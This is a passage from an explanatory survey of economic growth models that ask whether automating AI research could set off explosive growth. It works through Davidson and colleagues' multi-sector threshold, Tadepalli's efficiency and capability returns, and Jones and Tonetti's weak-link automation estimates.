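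A value of σ below 1 also allows a large temporary acceleration. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), calculates that with σ at 0.83, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most about 30 times faster. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, the maximum is only 2, as in the earlier two-task example. Both values rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but a thirtyfold speed-up would produce more than two years of progress in a month. Whitfill has suggested in an online discussion that the elasticity could also change, starting above 1 and then falling, so that an explosion begins and then stops.

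### Efficiency and capability

In the equation at the start of this section, doubling software quality means having twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord remarks that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. The equation also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's counterexample is that no number of first-year computer science students could have done what Alec Radford did in leading the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

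Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, so doing the same task better or more cheaply both count. Capability is the share m of research tasks that AI can do at all. The model uses the task structure of Aghion and colleagues, with compute in place of capital and σ, now the elasticity across research tasks, below 1. Efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−μ). With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an explosion requires both

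λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first ratio is the return on efficiency, and the second is the return on capability. The lower of the two determines the outcome, so very fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

Progress can explode if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable, even though people always keep some of the work. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck, as in the earlier example of a superintelligence that makes 90 percent of tasks free. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce does not grow.

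Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimates how working time is spread across short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of the growth in the horizon, because the rest came from more training compute.

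The estimated return on capability is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 8.2. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual log growth in efficiency (0.92) by annual log growth in research staff (0.86) and gets a return of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.5. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which input ranges seem reasonable.

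The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust, because the return on efficiency is lower than the return on capability in 80 percent of the simulations. The estimate of how working time is spread rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, but the return on capability is still about 1.4 when Tadepalli uses the lowest value considered for that estimate and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The return on efficiency has no such margin. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth produces an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

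The model leaves out experimental compute. Including it raises the growth in research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers the return on efficiency to 0.8. The model also treats better-than-human judgement about which research to pursue as only a gain in efficiency, so it could fail to predict an explosion that superhuman researchers would cause.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

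One can ask more directly how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort, research effort to AI capability, and capability to software efficiency. If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

They set the first response at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and set the third response at 6.5. The second response must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model raised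 its research productivity by that much.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain than the threshold requires. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

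The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the 9 percent averages more than a year in which the benefits were growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold also depends on the estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which the reported gains would already exceed.

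Better evidence would have to come from the laboratories. They publish almost nothing on how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, or on how fast their software efficiency has improved since 2024. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but code counts are a poor substitute for this evidence because more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries.

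Experiments on autonomous research give a reason to expect AI progress to come in spurts instead of accelerating steadily. In METR's tests, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements at first, but progress flattened out after a few thousand dollars of spending, while further spending on human researchers kept producing gains. This fits Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, in which apples represent possible improvements and AI can pick every apple up to a certain height. Once the lower branches are bare, more agents of the same ability add little, and further progress depends on a more capable model that can reach higher. The tests covered one small optimisation problem, and the agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about research as a whole.

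Some improvements also have strict limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may accelerate most at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as optimising code or proving theorems, without becoming much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Software progress could then accelerate for some time with little effect on economic output.

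## Davidson and co-authors: feedback between research fields and the whole economy

Better AI software can speed up further software research. It can also supply AI labour to chip designers, laboratories and factories, and the extra output can pay for more chips to run that labour on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one semi-endogenous growth model. In this model, combined progress in several fields can produce explosive growth even if progress in any one of them would not be enough.

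### How the sectors feed one another

The model describes an innovation network, a set of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The version for AI has three sectors: software quality S, hardware quality H (the computing power that a dollar of chips provides) and general technology A, which covers everything else that raises productivity. Each has its own idea production function:

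dS/dt = θ_S R_S^λ S^(1−β_S)

dH/dt = θ_H R_H^λ H^(1−β_H)

dA/dt = θ_A R_A^λ A^(1−β_A)

Both λ and β can differ between the fields, and so can the return to research, r = λ/β.

AI labour Z is software quality multiplied by the stock of compute, Z = S × C. In each sector AI does a share m of the tasks and people do the rest, which makes research effort

R = L^(1−m) Z^m

The model sets σ to 1, as Zeira's does. If AI does 20 percent of the research in a field, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort there by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 percent.

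Goods production uses the same mix of people and AI, together with ordinary capital and general technology. A constant share s of output Y pays for new chips, which add s × H × Y to the stock of compute each year. This creates the economic feedback loop, in which higher output leads to more AI labour, which raises output again and also speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop also works inside a single company, where revenue from better models pays for more compute and data, and they think this is already happening.

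The feedback between population and ideas was an older form of this loop. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth was roughly proportional to population over the past million years. The loop weakened once families no longer had more children as they grew richer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that AI could revive it, because an economy can turn output into AI researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

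### Two fields that cross the threshold together

Consider only software and hardware, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed chip budget. Let λ = 1, β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, so r is 1 for software and 5 for hardware, close to the historical estimates. Suppose AI does 60 percent of software research and 10 percent of hardware research, and firms replace chips quickly enough for compute to rise in line with H.

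A 1 percent improvement in either field raises AI labour by 1 percent. The table shows how this changes the flow of new ideas, including the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| | After 1% better software | After 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of new software ideas | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Flow of new hardware ideas | +0.1% | +0.9% |

If software improves by 1 percent and hardware by 0.73 percent, the flow of software ideas rises by 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.73 = 1.04 percent, and the flow of hardware ideas by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.76 percent. Each flow rises by about 1.04 times as much as the stock it adds to, so both growth rates go up. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, the amount by which one round of feedback multiplies improvements made in this ratio. Growth is explosive when the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1, however many sectors there are.

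The eigenvalue is only 0.8 if people do all the hardware research, and 0.9 if they do all the software research instead. Multiplying each field's automated share by its r and adding the results is a shorter test that gives the same answers. Software contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and hardware contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so each is below 1 on its own but the sum is 1.1.

An economy just above the threshold can take a long time to reach a singularity. If hardware starts out improving by 50 percent a year and software by 70 percent, the singularity in this example is 50 years away. Doubling the automated share of hardware research to 20 percent raises the sum to 1.6. If both fields then start out improving by 50 percent a year, the singularity arrives after ten years.

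### The condition for the whole economy

With general technology and goods production included, the condition for explosive growth becomes

m_S r_S + m_H r_H + m_A r_A/(1−α) + m_Y > 1

where α is the exponent on ordinary capital and m_Y is the automated share of work in production. In words, the combined strength of technological and economic feedback must outweigh diminishing returns, which enter through r.

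General technology has a larger weight than its r alone would give it, because part of the output it adds becomes more machines, which raise output again. The last term reaches 1 when AI does all the work in production, as in the all-machine economy described earlier. That economy is exactly at the threshold, and automating any research pushes it over.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), the slides of a talk on an early version of the model, fills in the numbers. Labour's exponent is 0.6. For general technology r is 0.32 and for hardware it is 5, both from the work of Bloom and colleagues. For software the estimates are 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other programs, which the four economists round to 1. The condition is then

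m_S + 5 m_H + 0.53 m_A + m_Y > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share has to exceed 1/7.53, or 13 percent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists on the finished paper, gives the same threshold. Automating a task in hardware research counts most in both the column and the 2025 weights. According to the column, it counts about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods. On the 2025 weights, it counts five times as much as automating a task in production and nearly ten times as much as automating one in general research.

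Because σ is 1, m is also AI's share of spending on work, so at the 13 percent threshold, spending on AI would equal about 13 percent of what people are now paid. That is close to 8 percent of national income, far more than AI companies earn today. Workers using a chatbot for a few minutes a day does not bring the economy much closer to the threshold.

If the model is right, the last few percentage points of automation on the way there also raise growth far more than the first few. With the 2025 weights, the steady growth rate of output doubles when AI does 7 percent of tasks (Davidson and colleagues say 8 percent). It is 3.6 times the original rate at 10 percent and nine times at 12 percent.

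### A singularity in six years

In their paper's best-known result, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector. A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress then produces a singularity within six years.

| Sector | Share automated | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
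| Goods production | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| General research | 5% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

Software supplies three quarters of the total. On its own, it would need an r above 1, the software-only condition described earlier. With 5 percent automation in the other sectors, an r of about 0.67 is enough. This small amount of automation can therefore make up for returns in software that would otherwise be too low, and most of this effect comes from hardware.

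The next table, which again uses the 2025 weights, shows how much automation the other sectors need if the returns are less favourable. An r of 0.4 is the low end of the range that Davidson and Houlden used for software.

| r for software | Needed elsewhere if r for hardware is 5 | Needed elsewhere if r for hardware is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.825 | 3% | 7% |
| 1.3 | none | none |

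So the result survives a poor return in software or a poor return in hardware, but not easily both.

The date is less robust than the threshold. When AI does 5 percent of hardware research, even a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort there by only 41 percent. Chip progress therefore cannot speed up much within six years, so a date that early has to result almost entirely from software progress. The date depends on how fast software is improving when full automation begins and how far software's r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and warn that, near the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

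Korinek has also mentioned a shorter period, warning in Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek now leads research on transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that is trying to automate AI research, though Korinek's work on the 2026 paper dates from an earlier post at the University of Virginia. The institute's own model projects slower growth. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, which is enormous but far short of a singularity.

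### How good the estimates are

The figure for general technology hardly matters. Setting it to zero lowers the total in the six-year case from 1.33 to 1.30.

Hardware matters a good deal, and the evidence on it is the firmest of the three. Bloom and colleagues counted chip research spending in several ways, which imply an r of between 4.6 and 7.2, and the 2025 slides report no sign that diminishing returns in chips have been getting worse. But these estimates are for the number of transistors on a chip, while the model requires an estimate for the amount of AI work that a dollar of chips can do. The two may not move together, because memory, networking and power also limit what a data centre can do. The estimates also come from four decades in which transistors kept shrinking, and returns may not be the same once they can shrink no further.

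The previous section described how much of the measured progress in software depended on ever larger computers. This dependence is less of a problem here than in a model with fixed hardware, because compute keeps growing and methods that need scale remain useful. But if part of the measured software gain came from bigger computers, the model counts that part twice, once in r and once in C.

The economic loop has the least evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and show that including the loop requires estimating five more quantities: how strongly output responds to AI capability, how strongly capability responds to training compute and to data, and how strongly research responds to compute for experiments and to compute for running AI researchers. They leave the loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower than feedback within software.

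Without such estimates, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make informed guesses. They give even odds that software alone would sustain acceleration, about 65 percent for a loop through better chip technology, and about 80 percent for one through chip production. This order makes sense because better software and better chip designs both require ideas that get harder to find, whereas a second chip factory can largely copy the first.

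### When some tasks are essential

The results depend heavily on the assumption that σ equals 1. If it does, even a sector that is only 5 percent automated can grow to any size, given enough AI labour. If σ is 0.5, infinite AI labour in that sector would have only the same effect as adding about 5 percent more workers.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks of this kind are important. As AI labour becomes abundant, each further addition matters less and the feedback fades, an effect they call endogenous dampening. But they argue that AI also takes over new tasks, and they find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI does this fast enough.

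The task formula determines how fast automation must proceed to keep up with growth in AI labour. In a sector where AI does half the tasks and σ is 0.5, 1 percent more AI labour initially raises the sector's effective labour by 0.5 percent. The middle column shows how that response changes as AI labour grows and the automated share stays fixed. The last column shows the automated share that would keep the response at 0.5 percent.

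| AI labour relative to the start | Response if AI still does half the tasks | Automated share needed to keep it at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 97% |

Once AI does most of the work, the tasks left to people have to fall by about two thirds with each tenfold increase in AI labour. That may be plausible when AI labour takes a year or two to grow tenfold. Just before a singularity, it would grow tenfold in a month, then in a week, and people's remaining tasks would have to disappear just as quickly. The reply is therefore mathematically correct, but it now needs support for its assumptions about the speed of automation rather than the returns to research. The early version of the model took that speed as given, and automation that responds to economic conditions was among its stated omissions.

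The six-year case is vulnerable to this objection. Suppose σ is 0.5 outside software and the automated share there stays at 5 percent. After a tenfold rise in AI labour, those sectors contribute about 0.03 to the total instead of 0.33. Software could still improve explosively if its own r exceeds 1, since AI does all the work in that sector, but this would barely affect the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti, whose model centres on such weak links, still get explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years, according to a summary from Princeton (2026).

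The 2025 slides give two reasons why bottlenecks might matter less. The first is that algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments on the same computers. This fails if only experiments near the scale of the largest models are useful, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. The second is a 2024 study by Aum and Shin, which found that software substitutes for labour rather than complementing it. That study concerns software that people wrote for particular jobs, which may be a poor guide to AI that does research.

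Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, put fast, economy-wide automation first among the assumptions they expect to fail. They accept that a textbook growth model with innocent-looking parameters will produce explosive growth, and they believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But they think growth of 4 or 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that growth in US income per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

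### Factories, power and delay

The model has no construction delays, so output saved today immediately becomes a working data centre. Firms can expand as fast as they like without paying more for equipment. The derivation of the explosion condition also assumes that all machines and chips wear out within one period, so the whole stock is always new. This does not change the threshold for an explosion, but it makes any predicted date too early.

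Delay affects hardware more than software because a software improvement benefits every chip already installed, while a hardware improvement benefits only new ones. Economist Ben Golub highlights this difference in a review for Epoch AI of GATE, a related growth model. Hardware, which has the strongest feedback in the explosion condition, is therefore also one of the slowest fields to respond.

The earlier point about the length of a research cycle also applies to chips. Ord recounts a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI improves the chips it runs on, so that each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. But if designing, testing and manufacturing a new generation of chips takes at least six months, the chips are only 16 times faster after four years, and their speed then doubles every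 six months.

Growth in AI compute also depends on money and energy. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Much of that growth came from companies devoting a rising share of their spending to chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. The model holds this share constant, so compute can keep growing this fast only if chip improvement or output growth speeds up greatly. The 2025 slides also name energy as a possible bottleneck for everything else, and more AI labour can ease it only as fast as people or machines can build power stations.

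## Jones and Tonetti: how tasks left to people slow growth

The explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe can happen despite bottlenecks only if automation removes them fast enough. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how fast automation has spread through the US economy since 1950, then simulated what happens if it continues or speeds up. Every task in their model is essential, so the slowest to improve are weak links. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

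The paper is a working draft, and its numbers have changed several times. The version of 29 March 2026 sets σ at 0.3.

### Where past productivity growth came from

Firms in the model can do any task with machines or with people, and they choose whichever is cheaper. Switching a task to machines adds nothing to productivity at that moment, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the task starts to improve at the machines' pace. TFP growth is then

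TFP growth = b + s_K × d

where s_K is capital's share of income and d is the machines' lead, meaning how much faster machines get better at their tasks than people do at theirs. The term b covers everything else, including people getting better at their tasks and firms making better products.

Official statistics give TFP growth and s_K but not b or d. To separate b from d, Jones and Tonetti use the effect described earlier, in which automation concentrates the workforce on fewer tasks. If a fraction x of the tasks still left to people is automated each year, this alone raises labour's productivity by a fraction x/(1−σ) a year. They attribute any remaining growth in labour's productivity to b.

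In private business from 1950 to 2023, labour's productivity in this sense grew by 2.3 percent a year and x was 1.7 percent. Concentration therefore accounts for 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 points, which makes b about −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share of income was 35 percent, so the machines' lead was about 3.6 points a year. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied separately, the lead ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

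These leads are minimum values if firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. A value of b near zero is less surprising given that TFP already excludes the effect of longer schooling. For example, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

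### Using ChatGPT to date automation

x is the weakest number in this calculation because no statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They call the result a "heroic measurement".

In their printed example, on carmaking, Jones and Tonetti asked for 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task firms had automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks was estimated at 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by 1.7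 percent a year.

The estimates do not yet have standard errors. Jones and Tonetti plan to produce them by repeating the exercise many times. The carmaking instructions also refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, evidently left over from the agriculture instructions.

### Freezing automation in 1950

To estimate how much growth depended on automation, Jones and Tonetti suppose that automation had stopped in 1950, when machines did a third of tasks, but that those machines kept improving as fast as they actually did. When σ is below 1, income shifts away from whatever becomes plentiful, so capital's share falls to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and better machines add almost nothing to growth. TFP growth is at least 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

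The loss is smaller within single industries, partly because the data for most of them start only in 1987. It is 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and software, 28 percent in agriculture and 20 percent in computers.

The next table shows how the results for private business depend on the two uncertain inputs.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
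| Growth from people and other sources (b), at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people (d), at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

The main finding holds at σ = 0.1 but not when the automation rate is halved. Concentration then explains only 1.2 points of labour's productivity growth, b rises to 1.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved faster than people. With a lead of 0.1 points, the guaranteed loss from freezing automation would be less than 4 percent of TFP growth. The automation rate would be half as high if people still did 36 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 19 percent, and a language model could easily make an error of that size.

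The column for σ = 0.5 also looks wrong, because it implies that people, or everything other than machines, got worse by 0.9 percent a year for seven decades. If σ is 0.5, the true automation rate is probably closer to 1.1 percent, which would put b at about zero.

The published numbers have also changed. Pablo Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation and puts the machines' lead at 5 points. The historical evidence therefore supports a large role for automation more strongly than it supports any exact percentage.

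### Doing part of the economy infinitely well

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer an economy would be if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well. Put those tasks in one group, with output X, and all the others in a second group, with output N. With the weights absorbed into X and N, total output satisfies

Y^ρ = X^ρ + N^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If buyers spend a share s of income on the tasks in X, then X^ρ is s × Y^ρ, and N^ρ is (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Now let X become infinite. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and X^ρ falls to zero, so only N^ρ is left. The ratio of new output to old is

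(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US output. Labour earns about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. The table shows output relative to its starting level. It also includes a column for work that makes up half the economy.

| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = one third) | Half of the economy |
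|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 | 512 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At σ = 0.3, infinitely good cognitive work makes the economy only 19 percent richer (the paper prints 1.18, a rounding error). According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Charles Jones's essay also gives a 19 percent gain, but from replacing cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, so Jones now seems to assume stronger bottlenecks than he did in March.

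The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work machines take over. If they move to the tasks that still need people and are equally good at them, labour in those tasks doubles. At σ = 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive work then rises from the published 19 percent to about 48 percent, which is still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

### How large is σ?

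Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues' survey of such studies supports an average elasticity of 0.3, while two more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace than it is when the set of automated tasks is fixed. These estimates should therefore be upper limits on σ. But they describe machines that could each do only a narrow range of work, and AI may be more flexible.

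Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of business output in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computers spread everywhere. If the elasticity (σ) is below 1, the share should fall as computing gets cheaper, but it fell surprisingly little. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, a tenfold fall in the price of computing would cut the share by four fifths. The price has fallen far more than tenfold since 2000, but the share has fallen by less than a third. Either new uses replaced most of the lost income, or σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume.

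Charles Jones points out that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so faster reading can make the rest more valuable. Rising demand for scans could also explain the growth in their numbers and pay.

The elasticity may change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models AI for computer vision as a technology with a fixed training cost, so it is profitable first in tasks that firms do on a large scale. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as adoption reaches a projected 23 percent of firms by 2035. Early automation could then look easy and mislead people about the remaining tasks. This elasticity differs from σ, though, because it also reflects firms' decisions about which tasks to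 automate.

The evidence supports a value below 1 for the economy as a whole but does not settle whether it is nearer 0.2 or 0.7. For cognitive work, a value of 0.2 implies a gain of 11 percent, while 0.7 implies a gain of about 160 percent.

### Two simulations of the future

The simulations add research to the model, using the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3 (the economy-wide estimate). R is now the output spent on research rather than the number of researchers. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

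Jones and Tonetti run two simulations of the model. In one, machines keep the 3.6-point lead measured for private business. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, and machines have a 9.5-point lead.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
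| Infinite income | after about two centuries, if machines can do every task | around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with no acceleration. For about 75 years, the model's results look the same whether machines will eventually do everything or 3 percent of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes under full automation but otherwise falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work, which they chose by introspection. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

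There is also a middle case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. Whether growth explodes then depends on

Φ = (λ/β) × (ε_L + ε_K × s_K/(1 − s_K))

where ε_L and ε_K are the percentage gains in people's and machines' productivity from 1 percent more ideas. The term s_K/(1 − s_K) allows for machines producing output that pays for more machines. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

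If past patterns continue, with λ/β at one third, ε_L at 0.5, ε_K at 4.13 and a long-run capital share of about 36 percent, then Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95. With population growing by 1 percent a year, output per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year. The slow simulation is therefore just short of an explosion. Φ would exceed 1 if capital's long-run share were 38 percent and nothing else changed, so the slow transition is a firmer result than the eventual outcome.

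In the computer-industry simulation, ε_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. The earlier rule for explosion dates gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or 23 years after 2020, but the full simulation takes about 40 years because weak links delay the explosion. The date also depends on growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual long-run rate. An economy that starts to automate this fast in 2030 rather than 2020 would reach the explosion about a decade later.

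Jones and Tonetti's January draft showed larger gains, with income in the slow case 19 percent higher by 2060. The fast case has become faster since March. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), discusses a version in which σ is 0.2 and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Growth is faster despite stronger bottlenecks, so σ alone does not determine the forecast.

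Weak links may not delay harm the way they slow growth. Jones warns that someone using a powerful AI needs to break only one link to do great damage, for example by hacking the financial system. Jones thinks spending a third of a percent of US output, or about $100 billion a year, on AI safety would be easy to justify.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Jones and Tonetti treat research like any other production, so a single process automates both. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research itself. (Both Joneses wrote the 2017 paper with Aghion.) In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. He aims to measure the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase used by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for how much faster progress becomes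 when machines get smarter.

For a small improvement, the answer is simply the machines' share of research spending. That share is about one third, so machines that are 1 percent better speed up progress by a third of a percent. For larger improvements the effect fades, and the limit for infinitely good machines is

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

With s at one third and σ at 0.5, progress becomes at most 1.5² = 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times in the formula for the whole economy. The laboratory gains more because it can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. But many research machines are not AI. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, the maximum falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

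Automating the tasks people still do makes a much larger difference. The table assumes that machines start out doing half of all research tasks and that σ is 0.5.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress if machines become 10 times better | Speed of progress if machines become infinitely good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
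| 80% | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative for a field if it makes progress there ten times faster. However intelligent it is, AI can't do this until it takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. If it takes over 80 percent of their tasks, being about ten times better than people at those tasks is nearly enough. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where almost all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where much of the effort goes into experiments.

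The value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated how individual researchers' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The elasticity was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences between people, so they may not apply to machines. Jones adds that computers have become much faster, but economics research has not sped up nearly as much.

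Baumol's cost disease then creates a second set of bottlenecks in the wider economy, which limit the gains from faster research. A much smaller acceleration would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be almost 50 times higher instead of about 15 times.

### Objections and replies

Charles Jones describes the perspective in his published essay as "inherently speculative" and likely to prove wrong in many ways. Kling (2026) reproduces the passage in *AI links, 8/21/2026*.

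σ may be higher than 0.3. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as people's rate of improvement plus x/(1−σ), all divided by output growth. With 0.5 percent for people, 1.7 percent for x and 3 percent for output growth, Φ is about 1 at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.5 it is 1.3, so growth eventually explodes, but under the rule for explosion dates this is more than 160 years away. Raising x to the computer industry's 4 percent makes Φ about 2 even with σ at 0.3. A higher σ would therefore greatly increase the immediate gains from AI, but the date of an explosion depends more on how fast machines take over new tasks.

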